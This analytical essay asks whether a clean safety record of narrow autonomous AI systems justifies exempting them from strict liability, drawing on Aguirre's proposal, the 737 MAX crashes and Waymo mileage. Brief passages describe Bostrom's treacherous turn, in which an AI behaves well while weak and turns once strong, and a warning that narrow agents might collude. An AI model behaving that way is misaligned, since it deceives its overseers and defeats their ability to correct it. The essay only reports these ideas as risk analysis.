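# What a Short Record Without Catastrophes Shows About Superhuman Narrow Autonomous Systems

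## The case for exempting narrow AI and its appeal to past safety

Narrow artificial intelligence is AI built for one task or a few related tasks, such as playing chess, predicting the shapes of proteins or driving a car. General-purpose AI, such as the language models behind ChatGPT and Claude, handles a wide range of tasks, including some that nobody trained it for. Proposals to restrict advanced AI mostly target general-purpose systems. Some would exempt narrow systems from the strictest rules even when those systems are autonomous (they act without a person approving each action) and superhuman (they do their task better than the best people). One possible reason for the exemption is that such systems have been running for years and none has caused a catastrophe. How strongly that record supports an exemption depends partly on statistics and partly on exactly which systems the proposals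 would exempt.

### Three properties and a safe harbor

Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (March 2025) sets out one such proposal in detail. Aguirre is a physics professor affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, an organisation that campaigns on the risks of AI. He thinks the danger is most acute where three properties meet: autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth of scope and adaptability) and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). In his view, only humans currently combine all three at a high level. He defines full artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a machine that combines them at or above the level of top human experts, and he wants nobody to build one until it can be shown to be controllable.

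He also gives rough tests for when a system is strong in each property:

| Property | Strong when the system... | Examples | Non-examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | performs many-step tasks or complex real-world actions without significant human oversight, or could easily be made to | self-driving cars, trading bots | GPT-4, image classifiers |
| Generality | has a wide scope, performs tasks outside its deliberate training and can learn new ones | GPT-4, MuZero | AlphaFold, self-driving cars |
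| Intelligence | matches human experts on the tasks it does best | AlphaFold, MuZero, o3 | GPT-4, Siri |

MuZero is a game-playing program and AlphaFold predicts protein structure. Both are from Google DeepMind, while o3 is an OpenAI reasoning model. Aguirre sets the bar for intelligence at expert level, which is lower than superhuman as this report uses the term. He lists the self-driving car as an example of autonomy and as a non-example of generality, but he does not say whether it meets his bar for intelligence.

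Aguirre wants strict liability for systems strong in all three properties. A developer would pay for harm even if it had been careful, as people who transport explosives or radioactive waste already must, whereas the ordinary rule in the United States makes it pay only if it was careless. Liability would also be joint and several, so it would cover every party responsible for the system and leave them to divide the bill. Executives would be personally liable for gross negligence.

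A safe harbor exempts a system from this regime and returns it to ordinary fault-based liability. Aguirre offers one to systems that are weak, narrow or passive, to systems trained and run on little enough computing power, and to systems guaranteed to be safe, secure and controllable. A narrow system has a fixed and quite limited scope of tasks for which the developer specifically designed and trained it. To claim a safe harbor, the developer has to present a safety case, a structured argument that the system meets the condition, and an agency or an accredited auditor has to approve it. For the harbor based on computing power, credible estimates are enough.

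Aguirre gives the self-driving car as an example of a system that is autonomous and narrow. It would be exempt only from the enhanced liability and would remain subject to the considerable regulation that already applies to it. Aguirre says that systems with two of the three properties have wider uses but carry higher risk and will take major efforts to manage, so the exemption does not imply that self-driving cars are safe or that narrow systems in general need little oversight. He compares a tool to a chainsaw, which is less alarming than a pet tiger but can still cut off a leg. In his scheme of risk tiers, a system strong in two properties needs registration before training. Before deployment, it needs independent audits and a safety case showing that the risk of major harm is below an authorised level. He would probably move an expert virology system to a higher tier even if it were both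 narrow and passive.

Aguirre also wants guarantees that limit what a system can do, to the degree that it acts autonomously. He defines a guarantee as a probability together with "a reason to believe that number". Engineers in other safety-critical fields already publish figures such as the mean time between failures. Aguirre prefers formal proof as the reason, but a long record of safe operation is another obvious candidate, which raises the question of what number such a record can support.

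The Future of Life Institute's later model bill for US states, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), would impose strict liability on the developers of frontier models for catastrophic harm, treating it as the product of an ultra-hazardous activity. According to the one-page summary (Future of Life Institute, 2026), the bill covers only general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and excludes "narrow, single-task tools". A companion bill on product liability (Future of Life Institute, 2026) contains the same exclusion. This is a larger concession than Aguirre's, because he requires a developer to make a case to someone before receiving the safe harbor, while these bills exclude makers of narrow tools automatically. The exclusion therefore depends more heavily on whatever reason there is for trusting narrow systems as a class.

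### Reasons that need no track record

Aguirre's own reason for exempting narrow systems is that he thinks their scope is predictable, not that they have been safe in the past. A top chess program makes moves that no human could foresee (otherwise the human could beat it), but it generally does nothing except play chess. General systems can surprise their makers both in the kinds of things they do and in the results.

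Other writers are similarly lenient for different reasons. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), suggest that people might operate narrow agents safely if limits on the agents' capabilities make loss of control unlikely enough. Developers could tighten these limits by restricting a system to actions in its own domain, such as driving a car or running a drug-discovery robot. They caution, however, that several narrow systems might collude. The researcher Eric Drexler focuses on goals. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, as summarised in *Book Review* (2019), he argues that a superintelligent service would map inputs to outputs in one domain and would not need the humanlike structure of desires that makes a general agent dangerous. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, quoted in the University of Louisville's *Heading off catastrophe*, distinguishes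 narrow systems from general ones by how they can be tested. Testers can probe a narrow system with edge cases, which are unusual requests at the limits of its task, but he holds that general intelligence has no such edges.

These reasons are claims about a system's design, and whether they are true doesn't depend on how long the system has run without an accident. The appeal to past safety is a claim about the system's record. It is easy to let confidence in one kind of claim raise confidence in the other without noticing.

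### The argument from the record

Put as premises and a conclusion, the appeal to past safety runs like this:

1. Autonomous, superhuman narrow systems have been in service for a considerable time.
2. None of them has caused a catastrophe.
3. If such systems caused catastrophes often enough to justify the strictest rules, at least one would probably have happened by now.
4. The systems that the exemption would cover are similar enough to those already in service for the same rate to apply.

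Conclusion: narrow systems of this kind cause catastrophes too rarely to justify the strictest rules.

A full statement of this argument is hard to find in print, although parts of it are common. The forum post *AGI soon, but Narrow works Better* mentions in passing that driverless vehicles have a better safety record than the average human. This comparison is about ordinary crashes, so it provides little evidence about catastrophes, and its benchmark is the average human, so it concerns a looser sense of "superhuman".

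The closest thing to a full version of the appeal to past safety comes from an opponent, the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an extract from the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, describes a hypothetical future in which alarmists have repeatedly predicted intolerable harm from robots and been wrong each time. Automation has turned out safer than human operation on the whole, and smarter machines have had fewer accidents, so people infer that a still smarter machine will be safer still. Bostrom replies that the trend can reverse. A system with bad aims may behave well while it is weak, because good behaviour serves it then, and stop once it is strong enough to get its way. Bostrom calls this the treacherous turn.

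That answer applies only partly here. Bostrom's optimists reason from narrow machines to a general one, while the argument above goes from narrow machines to other narrow machines, which is a shorter step. A lane-keeping system is also unlikely to feign safety while it waits for a chance to cause harm. But even without such scheming, a safety record is evidence about the conditions under which it was collected, and applying it to other conditions requires assuming that they are similar.

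The best positive argument draws on decades of automation in dangerous settings. Arvind Narayanan and Kapoor's co-written essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, which presents AI as a "normal technology", gives nuclear reactor control as an example. Some of that work demands superhuman speed, so engineers have built narrow automatic tools for the fast parts while people keep control of the whole. In aviation, regulators have held AI to the existing safety standards. Narayanan and Kapoor find that safer self-driving car companies have also done better commercially: Waymo, which they describe as cautious, leads, while Uber had to sell its self-driving unit and Cruise lost its licence and was due to shut down. The response to failures also fits their account. Automated high-frequency trading probably contributed to the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden plunge in US share prices, and the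 authorities responded with new curbs such as circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too far.

This is a serious case, and anyone who expects every autonomous machine to end in disaster has to explain it. Narayanan and Kapoor credit the good results to regulation, limited scope, market pressure and human control, so their argument does not rest on the absence of catastrophes alone. If they are right, the record reflects how machines perform with these safeguards, and it supports an exemption only to the extent that the safeguards remain. Aguirre's treatment of the car meets that condition reasonably well because the car's existing regulation continues, but an exemption for a new kind of narrow system with no regulator of its own would not.

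The first objection is to the opening premise. Few of the systems in those decades of automation were both superhuman and able to do great harm. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, beat the best human players but could not hurt anyone. Reactor controls operate near enormous hazards, but they are faster than people at a small part of the job and work under human supervision. Statistical exposure is the amount of operation during which the event could have happened, so even a century of running chess engines would add none.

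Narayanan and Kapoor give some evidence for this objection. They compiled about 50 applications in which software predicts people's behaviour to make decisions about them, many with serious consequences, and found that most used simple statistical models that were decades old. They also note that AlphaZero, a later DeepMind program, learned its games within hours by playing against itself, while self-driving cars took more than two decades because safety concerns limited how far developers could scale up each round of testing. That caution is reassuring about how institutions behave, but it also means that capable systems have spent much less time in dangerous jobs than the phrase "decades of automation" suggests.

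The systems classed as narrow may also change. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) includes a scenario in which society restricts AGI but lets narrow superhuman systems drive cars and repair web security flaws without waiting for human approval. Some operators then pass off general systems as narrow ones to get the same freedom. The scenario is hypothetical, but a lenient exemption does create an incentive to mislabel systems, and a clean record earned by truly narrow systems would give regulators no evidence about the mislabeled ones.

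### Rate, exposure and the chance of seeing nothing

Only the claim that a catastrophe would probably have happened by now can be tested with arithmetic. The test uses the catastrophe rate, λ (lambda), and the total exposure, T. Exposure is measured here in system-years, where one system-year is one system in service for one year. The rate λ is the expected number of catastrophes per system-year, so the expected number over the whole record is λT.

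To get the chance of seeing none at all, cut the exposure into a large number n of equal slices, so thin that two catastrophes in one slice are out of the question. Each slice has a chance λT/n of containing a catastrophe and a chance 1 − λT/n of containing none. If the slices are independent, the chance that all of them are empty is (1 − λT/n) multiplied by itself n times, and as the slices get thinner this product approaches

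P(no catastrophe) = exp(−λT),

where exp(−x) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power −x. The derivation assumes that the rate stays constant and that a catastrophe in one slice makes no difference to the others. Real systems strain both assumptions, because developers change the software and because copies of one design share its faults.

Suppose the record amounts to 500 system-years, a round figure for illustration, not an estimate of actual service. Each independently developed design counts as one system, however many copies of it exist. If λ is 0.001, or one catastrophe per thousand system-years, then λT is 0.5, and the chance of a record with no catastrophes is exp(−0.5), or about 61%.

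So at that rate a clean record is the more likely outcome. But if 200 designs of this kind were in service at once, a rate of 0.001 would still mean a catastrophe about every five years on average. Whether that is often enough to justify the strictest rules is a political judgement, but many people would think it is. For them, the claim that a catastrophe would probably have happened by now fails on these numbers.

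The same 500 system-years are much more informative about higher rates. If λ is 0.01, the expected number of catastrophes is five and the chance of seeing none is below 1%, so a clean record would be strong evidence against a rate that high. If λ is 0.0001, the chance of seeing none is about 95%. The rule of three, a shortcut for estimating the highest rate that is still plausible after a clean record, comes from the same formula.

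The 61% is the probability of a clean record if the rate is 0.001. It is easily misread as the probability that the rate is 0.001 given a clean record, but calculating that also requires a view of which rates were plausible before the counting began.

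## Defining a catastrophe and checking that none has occurred

Whether a record is free of catastrophes depends on what type of harm the analyst counts, how much of it makes a catastrophe, how far the system must have caused it, and what period the record covers. If the analyst makes these choices before looking at the accidents, the record could turn out to contain a catastrophe, but choices made afterwards may guarantee that it doesn't.

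### Fixing the event in advance

Deaths are the easiest harm to count. Financial losses are harder because they can reverse. In the Flash Crash of 2010, share prices recovered most of their fall within the hour, so a very large loss at the lowest point had become much smaller by the close of trading. A definition based on financial losses therefore has to specify how long a loss must last.

Anyone defining a catastrophe must also decide whether near misses count. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff used a public database of AI incidents in which an event is "critical" if it killed or almost killed many people, or if it caused or almost caused serious disruption on a national or global scale. About 11% of major AI companies had a critical incident on record. If only human extinction counts as a catastrophe, the same database contains none. Freitas-Groff fitted curves to the death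 tolls to estimate the chance that a critical incident would kill everyone. The estimates ranged from zero to about 1 in 76,000, depending on the curve, and none of the curves passed a test of fit.

A catastrophe could be defined by any of three thresholds: 100 deaths, 10,000 deaths or a loss of $10 billion. A single airliner crash can kill 100 people, while killing 10,000 would take something like a dam failure, an epidemic or a war. The financial threshold picks out different events, since a fault that stopped a country's payments for a week might exceed it without killing anyone. If there has been no catastrophe at the 100-death threshold, there has been none at 10,000, but the absence of catastrophes at the higher threshold doesn't show how often smaller disasters happen. The definition also has to specify whether the deaths must come from one event. If self-driving cars killed 100 people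 in 100 separate crashes, some people would call that a catastrophe and others would count the deaths as ordinary road deaths.

An analyst can count only events that the system caused alone or, less strictly, any event to which it contributed. The time window includes both the period of service that the record covers and the time allowed afterward for harm to appear and for investigators to explain it.

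If an analyst sees that the worst accident in the record killed 189 people and then defines a catastrophe as 200 deaths, the count is guaranteed to be zero. The probability of a clean record is then 1 whatever the true rate, rather than exp(−λT). If the threshold is fixed in advance, a clean record over the 500 system-years used earlier is about 90 times as probable at a rate of 0.001 per system-year as at 0.01. Fitting the threshold to the record makes a clean record equally probable at both rates, so it gives no reason to prefer either. Choosing a convenient start date or meaning of "caused" has the same effect.

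Anyone defining a catastrophe now already knows something about past accidents, and this could influence the threshold they choose. The practical remedies are to use a threshold set for another purpose, such as one in a law or an insurance contract, or to publish the number of accidents that meet each of several thresholds, so readers can see where it stops being zero.

### The two 737 MAX crashes

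On 29 October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX operated by Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 another, operated by Ethiopian Airlines, crashed soon after leaving Addis Ababa and killed all 157. In both cases an automatic function had repeatedly pushed the nose down.

The function was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). Robert Sumwalt, then chairman of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), explained it to the Senate in *Aviation Safety and the Future of Boeing's 737 MAX* (Sumwalt, 2019). The MAX's new engines tended to push its nose up when the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, was already high. MCAS worked only in manual flight with the flaps retracted. When a sensor showed too high an angle, MCAS moved the stabiliser, the horizontal surface at the tail, to bring the nose down. Pilots could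 stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the high reading persisted, MCAS issued another nose-down command five seconds after they released the switches.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA, 2020) identified the design faults that made this dangerous. A single bad sensor could activate MCAS. Each command moved the stabiliser by a fixed amount regardless of its current position, so repeated commands could move it too far for the pilots to counter with the elevator, their main control for raising the nose.

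On the Lion Air flight, the left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in the last six minutes or so, and the crew countered each push until the final few. A different crew had faced the same fault on the aircraft's previous flight, and had switched off the electric trim and flown on by hand. On the Ethiopian flight, the gap between the sensors reached 59 degrees. That crew discussed the cutout switches and apparently used them, but the aircraft still crashed.

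Investigators disagreed about how to divide the blame. The final report by the Indonesian agency KNKT, *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), listed nine contributing factors for the Lion Air crash. Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* quotes the definition of a contributing factor as anything whose absence would have made the accident less likely or less severe. The nine factors included MCAS's reliance on one sensor and poor record-keeping in the maintenance log.

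The Ethiopian report placed nearly all the responsibility on Boeing's design. According to Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues*, American and French investigators broadly accepted the report's account of MCAS but thought that pilot training and performance were also key factors. The trade publication AIN (2022) reported that the NTSB wanted the probable cause to include both the nose-down commands and the crew's inadequate use of manual trim and management of thrust. The NTSB also thought that a foreign object, most likely a bird, had broken the Ethiopian aircraft's sensor.

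Both crashes still count if a contributing cause is enough, because all the investigators found that MCAS contributed to them. A rule that requires a sole cause would exclude both crashes, along with almost every other accident in a well-investigated industry.

The other definitions also matter. The table's baseline is an automatic function that was built for one task, acts without approval of each action, and contributes to at least 100 deaths in one crash. Each row changes one element of that baseline.

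| Definition | Catastrophes counted |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 2 |
| Crashes that share a fault count as one event | 1 |
| The threshold is 10,000 deaths | 0 |
| The function must be the sole cause | 0 |
| "Autonomous" means that the crew cannot override it | 0 |
| "Superhuman" is required, in the sense of better than the best pilots | 0 |
| "Narrow AI" means software that learned from data | 0 |

The crashes less clearly meet a financial threshold of $10 billion. Grounding the fleet cost Boeing about $20 billion directly, so they meet it if the cost of the regulators' response counts as harm from the function.

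MCAS was certainly narrow. It was autonomous in that it acted without the pilots' approval, although Aguirre's test of complex action without significant human oversight is harder to apply to a single movement with two pilots watching. It was not superhuman in any ordinary sense, because it relied on one sensor where a pilot could compare two, and it kept pushing the nose down when a competent pilot would have stopped. On the looser reading of "superhuman", it may have qualified while its sensor worked, by trimming the aircraft more promptly and consistently than a typical pilot, but that would need evidence.

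The argument from the record concerns superhuman systems, so it is fair to leave out the two MAX crashes because MCAS was not superhuman, provided that safe systems are left out by the same rule. That rule excludes most other cockpit automation, which leaves far less service to cite as evidence. Anyone who still counts decades of cockpit automation as part of the clean record has to count the crashes too.

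### Catastrophes that the record could miss

Even with a good definition, a count of zero covers only known catastrophes. Suppose each catastrophe has a chance d of becoming public and being traced to the system responsible. If that chance is the same for every catastrophe and independent of the others, the expected number on record falls from λT to dλT, and the chance that the record shows none becomes exp(−dλT).

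If catastrophes occur at a rate of 0.01 per system-year, the chance of none occurring in 500 system-years is about 0.7%. If only half of catastrophes are detected, the chance that the record shows none rises to 8%, and if only a fifth are detected, it rises to 37%. Missing half the catastrophes weakens the evidence as much as halving the number of system-years would.

Secrecy is one reason events go missing from the record. Armed forces classify accidents with their weapons, and trading firms guard their algorithms. A death toll of 10,000 would be very hard to hide, but a targeting program's part in it might not be. Likewise, the public may learn that a firm failed without learning that its software caused the loss. Outsiders can rarely estimate d for secret systems. When they can't, it is safer to leave those systems out of both the count and the exposure than to treat a lack of reports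 as safe service.

Harm can also be public without anyone tracing it to the system. A month after the Lion Air crash, an Indonesian investigator said it was too early to tell whether the anti-stall system had contributed, according to DW's *Crashed Lion Air plane not airworthy* (2018). The preliminary findings drew attention to equipment failures and the airline's safety measures, so someone counting catastrophes that week could reasonably have attributed the crash to poor maintenance. The FAA had already issued an emergency directive nine days after the crash, but it grounded the fleet only on 13 March 2019, after satellite data and wreckage from the second crash suggested a link with the first.

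Many pilots had never heard of MCAS, which didn't help. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* has a section headed "A Plan to Downplay MCAS". Fierce Electronics' *Boeing allowed “culture of concealment” in 737 MAX design, report says* relays the accusation that Boeing hid the function's existence from MAX pilots. But Boeing had sent airlines information about MCAS four months before the second crash, as the NTSB pointed out in criticising the Ethiopian report.

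Harm caused by an automated system is easier to trace in aviation than in almost any other field. Airliners carry flight recorders, and independent agencies can spend years investigating a single crash. The final Indonesian report took a year and the Ethiopian one almost four. Most other narrow systems have neither recorders nor dedicated investigators, and their harm may be spread thinly, as when a medical program makes slightly worse decisions about many patients who were already ill. The most recent years of any record should therefore count as provisional, since some harm may not yet have been traced to the system that caused it.

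The remaining gap comes from systems withdrawn before they could do much damage. Cruise, the robotaxi company owned mostly by General Motors, is an example. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car struck her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. She survived with serious injuries. California suspended the company's driverless permits that month, and Cruise took its driverless cars off the road nationwide. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

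One seriously injured person is far below any of the thresholds above, so Cruise adds no catastrophe. Its service should be counted only up to the day it was withdrawn. A study of the systems in use today should still include discontinued products, because catastrophes are a common reason for discontinuing them. Regulators grounded the MAX because of its crashes, and it returned only with a changed MCAS. A rule that excluded every withdrawn design would also exclude the original version and both crashes, which is another way of producing a zero by construction.

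Keeping Cruise in the record solves only part of the problem, because withdrawing a design also changes the rate that the record measures. Suppose ten designs enter service. Eight have a catastrophe rate of 0.0001 per year and two have a rate of 0.05. If regulators remove the two high-rate designs after one year, the expected number of catastrophes over ten years is about 0.11, and the chance of a clean record is 90%. If nobody removes them, the expected number is about 1 and the chance of a clean record is 37%. The average rate per year of service is nearly eight times higher when the two designs stay in service.

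Like the wider record of automation, a record without catastrophes that includes Cruise applies only where similar safeguards remain. For Cruise, the safeguard was a regulator that could suspend a permit within weeks.

### Catastrophes that leave no observers

A catastrophe that killed everyone would leave nobody to record it. In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) argued that the Earth's long survival cannot show that planet-destroying events are rare, because observers can only find themselves in places that have escaped destruction.

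Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, developed the idea into a general warning about natural risks such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes. The anthropic shadow is their name for the part of possible history that nobody could look back on. In their simplest model, a catastrophe has probability P in some past period, and humanity survives it with probability Q. People can exist afterwards in two ways: either there was no catastrophe, with probability 1 − P, or there was one and they survived, with probability PQ. Among worlds that still have people in them, the share with a catastrophe in their past is therefore

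PQ / (1 − P + PQ).

If P is 0.5 and Q is 0.1, the share is 1 in 11. The true chance was 1 in 2, which is 5.5 times as high, and this ratio grows without limit as Q approaches zero. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that estimates from the historical record will be too low, and that such estimates deserve no confidence for events that nobody would survive.

The philosopher Teruji Thomas thinks that this is a mistake. The figure of 5.5 answers the question of what survivors should expect to find in their past if they already know that the chance is 1 in 2. Someone estimating a risk has the opposite problem of knowing what happened and wanting to infer the chance. Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, imagines n generations with a chance P of an eruption before each. If there were k eruptions and life survived them all, the probability of that history is proportional to

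Pᵏ(1 − P)ⁿ⁻ᵏ × Qᵏ.

The factor Qᵏ does not contain P, so it drops out when we compare values of P. The remaining formula is the one for estimating the bias of a coin from k heads in n tosses, and the best estimate is the observed frequency, k/n. The formula for a series of disasters in *Anthropic Shadow* has the same structure. Correcting for the shadow means treating survival as given and updating only on the frequency of eruptions. But survival is also evidence, and it favours low rates. According to Thomas, the two effects cancel, and the 2010 argument went wrong by considering only one of them.

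The reply also covers events that nobody survives. If Q is zero, the chance of surviving n generations is (1 − P)ⁿ, which is high when P is small and tiny when P is large, so long survival is still evidence against a high rate.

Thomas argues that a record without catastrophes can be evidence that they are rare, even for survivors who could not have observed anything else. In Thomas's example, Jack lives on Earth and would not exist if an eruption had ended life there, while Jill lives on Mars and would exist either way. Jill studies the Earth's history, finds no such eruptions and concludes that they are rare, which seems reasonable. Jack can know everything she knows about that history. The only difference is that each knows which of the two they are, and Thomas sees no reason why that should change what Jack concludes about eruptions.

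The most disputable step is Thomas's earlier assumption that people should match their confidence to the known chances even when the outcome affects how many observers ever exist. Philosophers disagree about this, and Thomas expects it to be controversial. The arithmetic of the reply looks right, but whether the reply settles the matter depends on this assumption. The online essay *Against Anthropic Shadow* also concluded that the naive method is probably fine, though its author acknowledged a good chance of having missed something.

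For most claims about narrow AI, the dispute makes almost no difference. An accident that kills 100 or 10,000 people leaves billions of others to record it, so Q is practically 1 and the correction proposed in 2010 is negligible. Even if Q were as low as 0.99 and P were 0.5, the estimate would be off by only about half a percent. Freitas-Groff adds that man-made risks such as nuclear war and synthetic biology are too recent for this kind of selection to have affected them much.

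The anthropic shadow could matter only if someone cited the absence of human extinction as evidence that narrow systems cannot cause it. That absence is no evidence on the 2010 view, while on Thomas's view it is as strong as any other clean record of the same length. A few decades of service would still provide only weak evidence.

### Checking a claimed zero

- Who set the threshold, and had they already seen the accidents?
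- What is the count at 100 deaths, at 10,000 deaths and at a stated financial loss?
- Does an event count when the system was one cause among several?
- When a definition excludes an accident, does it also exclude similar systems that ran safely?
- Have investigators had time to explain the most recent accidents?
- What share of catastrophes would have become public and been traced to the system?
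- Do withdrawn systems stay in up to the date of withdrawal, along with any catastrophes they caused?
- Would anyone have survived to record the event?

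## Counting the systems and their years of service

Zero catastrophes in ten thousand system-years is much stronger evidence of a low catastrophe rate than zero in ten. The exposure, T in the formula exp(−λT), depends on which systems an analyst counts and in what unit. A copy-year is one installed copy in service for a year. A design-year is one independently developed design in service for a year, however many copies are running. For Waymo's driverless cars alone, T is about 271 million miles, 4,500 copy-years or 6 design-years.

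### The inclusion test

This section uses the baseline definition from the 737 MAX table, an event that kills at least 100 people, with the system as a contributing cause. Deaths on the same day also count as one event if a single fault caused them through many copies of the system. Without this rule, a car or a medical pump, which can rarely kill more than a few people at once, would almost never qualify.

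A system's service belongs in the record only if the answer to each of these questions is yes:

1. Is the system narrow, meaning built for one task or a small family of tasks?
2. Does it act without a person approving each action?
3. Is it superhuman, meaning better at the task than the best human performers?
4. Could it have caused the defined catastrophe in the conditions where it actually ran?

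All four conditions have to hold at the same time, so years in which a car had a safety driver don't count, and neither do years before the system became good enough.

Narrowness is usually easy to judge, but the category needs a minimum standard. Aguirre's examples of narrow AI range from chess programs to Siri. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) points out that computers have long beaten people at floating-point arithmetic. If that were enough, every spreadsheet would count as a superhuman narrow system. *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the "Levels of AGI", puts calculators and compilers in a separate class of narrow software that is not AI. The test here is looser and includes automation that follows fixed rules, such as train control, as long as the system chooses its actions in response to sensors or incoming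 data.

Autonomy is harder to judge because most systems have some human help. Waymo's cars can contact a human agent for extra information in confusing situations. The agent doesn't approve each action, so the cars count as autonomous, and Waymo cites an outside audit to support that description.

Morris and colleagues give a usable scale for skill. A competent system matches at least the median skilled adult, an expert system the 90th percentile and an exceptional system the 99th, while a superhuman system outperforms everybody. The scale compares systems with people who have the relevant skill, so a chess program has to beat chess players rather than the general public. A safety record depends on performance in use, which they warn can be worse than performance on a test. For example, they rate the image generator DALL-E 2 as expert in principle but perhaps only competent when users struggle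 to write good prompts.

### Stockfish, AlphaZero and AlphaFold

Morris and colleagues name three superhuman narrow systems: the chess engine Stockfish, the game-playing program AlphaZero and the protein-structure predictor AlphaFold. They are among the clearest cases of superhuman skill, but none of them passes the fourth question.

Stockfish and AlphaZero output moves in a game. In July 2022 a chess-playing robot in Moscow broke a seven-year-old opponent's finger, but the danger came from the arm and its controller and would have been the same with a stronger chess engine. AlphaFold outputs a predicted structure, and a scientist decides what to do with it. Someone might use the prediction to do harm, but a person would then have acted, so AlphaFold fails the second question too.

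Morris and colleagues also have a scale for autonomy, which runs from no AI to a fully autonomous agent. They put the use of AI for scientific discovery, such as protein folding, one level below the top, where the AI drives the work and a person guides it or does parts of it. A system like AlphaFold can therefore rank near the top for both skill and autonomy without being able to move anything in the world. In 2023 they marked the top level as not yet unlocked and expected only very capable general systems to unlock it. A driverless taxi fits awkwardly into that scheme, so the simpler question about approval works better here.

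Even the historical systems are hard to classify. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* treats Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, as an early example of superhuman performance. Morris and colleagues put it one level lower, in the exceptional class with AlphaGo. This disagreement doesn't affect the exposure, because Deep Blue couldn't hurt anyone. But if careful people disagree about a chess system, when every game has a result and every player has a rating, they will disagree much more about driving systems.

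### Waymo's mileage and fleet

Waymo runs the best-documented fleet of autonomous machines that can kill people. It publishes its "rider-only" mileage, the distance its cars have covered with no human driver. Through June 2026 the total was 271.3 million miles in five areas: 92.1 million in Phoenix, 82.4 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67.1 million in Los Angeles, 21.1 million in Austin and 8.6 million in Atlanta. Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Waymo's parent company Alphabet, put the total above 300 million in late October 2026, according to 观点新媒体's *Alphabet：Waymo自动驾驶里程已超3亿英里* (2026).

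| Through | Driverless miles, cumulative |
|---|---|
| June 2025 | 96 million |
| September 2025 | 127 million |
| December 2025 | 170.7 million |
| March 2026 | over 220 million |
| June 2026 | 271.3 million |
| Late October 2026 | over 300 million |

The June 2025 figure is from Understanding AI's *Very few of Waymo’s most serious crashes were Waymo’s fault*, and the September figure is from its *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*. Waymo's December total covered four areas. Waymo (2026) added Atlanta in the March update, so a few million of the miles added that quarter come from earlier service that the company had not counted before.

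Although the cars have been driverless since 2020, nearly two-thirds of the miles through June 2026 date from the final twelve months. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger 2026), a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, reports 74,000 driverless miles in Phoenix in 2020, 70,000 in San Francisco in 2022 and 140,000 in Los Angeles in 2023. By 2024 the three cities together accounted for about 39 million.

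Waymo's fleet has grown along with its mileage, from roughly 1,500 cars in May 2025 to 2,500 that November. *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) relays a Bloomberg estimate for the start of September 2026, with over 1,200 cars in San Francisco, over 900 in Los Angeles and over 500 in Phoenix. All the cities with specific figures add up to at least 3,600 cars, and a few other cities had dozens each. *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) puts the fleet at 4,000 in October 2026 and reports a plan for 20,000 by the end of 2027.

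Converting miles to copy-years requires the distance that one car covers in a year:

1. In June 2026 Waymo was driving more than 4 million miles a week, or about 208 million a year.
2. The fleet that month was probably around 3,500 cars, judging by the later counts. Dividing gives about 60,000 miles per car per year, or a little over 160 a day.
3. 271.3 million miles divided by 60,000 is about 4,500 copy-years.

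The second step is the weak point because cars may have driven more miles in some years than in others. In the last quarter of 2025, some 2,500 cars drove about 44 million miles, a yearly rate of 70,000 miles per car. At that rate the total is 3,900 copy-years, and at 50,000 miles per car it is 5,400.

Other sources may base a "vehicle-year" on a different vehicle. An average American driver covers about 13,500 miles a year, so the same 271.3 million miles equal about 20,000 driver-years. Waymo describes them as over 300 human lifetimes of driving. All of these figures are correct, but the larger ones make the record sound longer than it is.

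#### Is the Waymo driver superhuman?

If "superhuman" means only better than a typical driver, there is good evidence that Waymo's cars qualify. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places, or about 3 crashes where 58 would be expected. It reports 82% fewer crashes with any injury. Teoh and colleagues used crash reports to judge which incidents a reasonable person would have reported to the police, and found that the rate of these through 2024 was 68% below that of human drivers. This reduction is smaller than those Waymo reports, but it is for a different and milder kind of crash.

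*We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, January 2026) disputes even the looser claim. Its position still holds for deaths. Waymo itself says it hasn't driven enough miles for a statistically significant comparison of fatal crashes, and it doesn't report them as a separate category.

On the strict reading, beating Waymo's benchmark isn't enough, because the benchmark is the average driver, and that average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. Waymo also cites a tougher comparison, an insurance study over 25 million miles in which its cars had 90% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers of recent car models. In its research on collision avoidance, the company also compares its software with a model of an unimpaired driver who is watching the conflict. But nobody knows how many miles people drive in that state, so Waymo can't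 turn this comparison into a crash rate.

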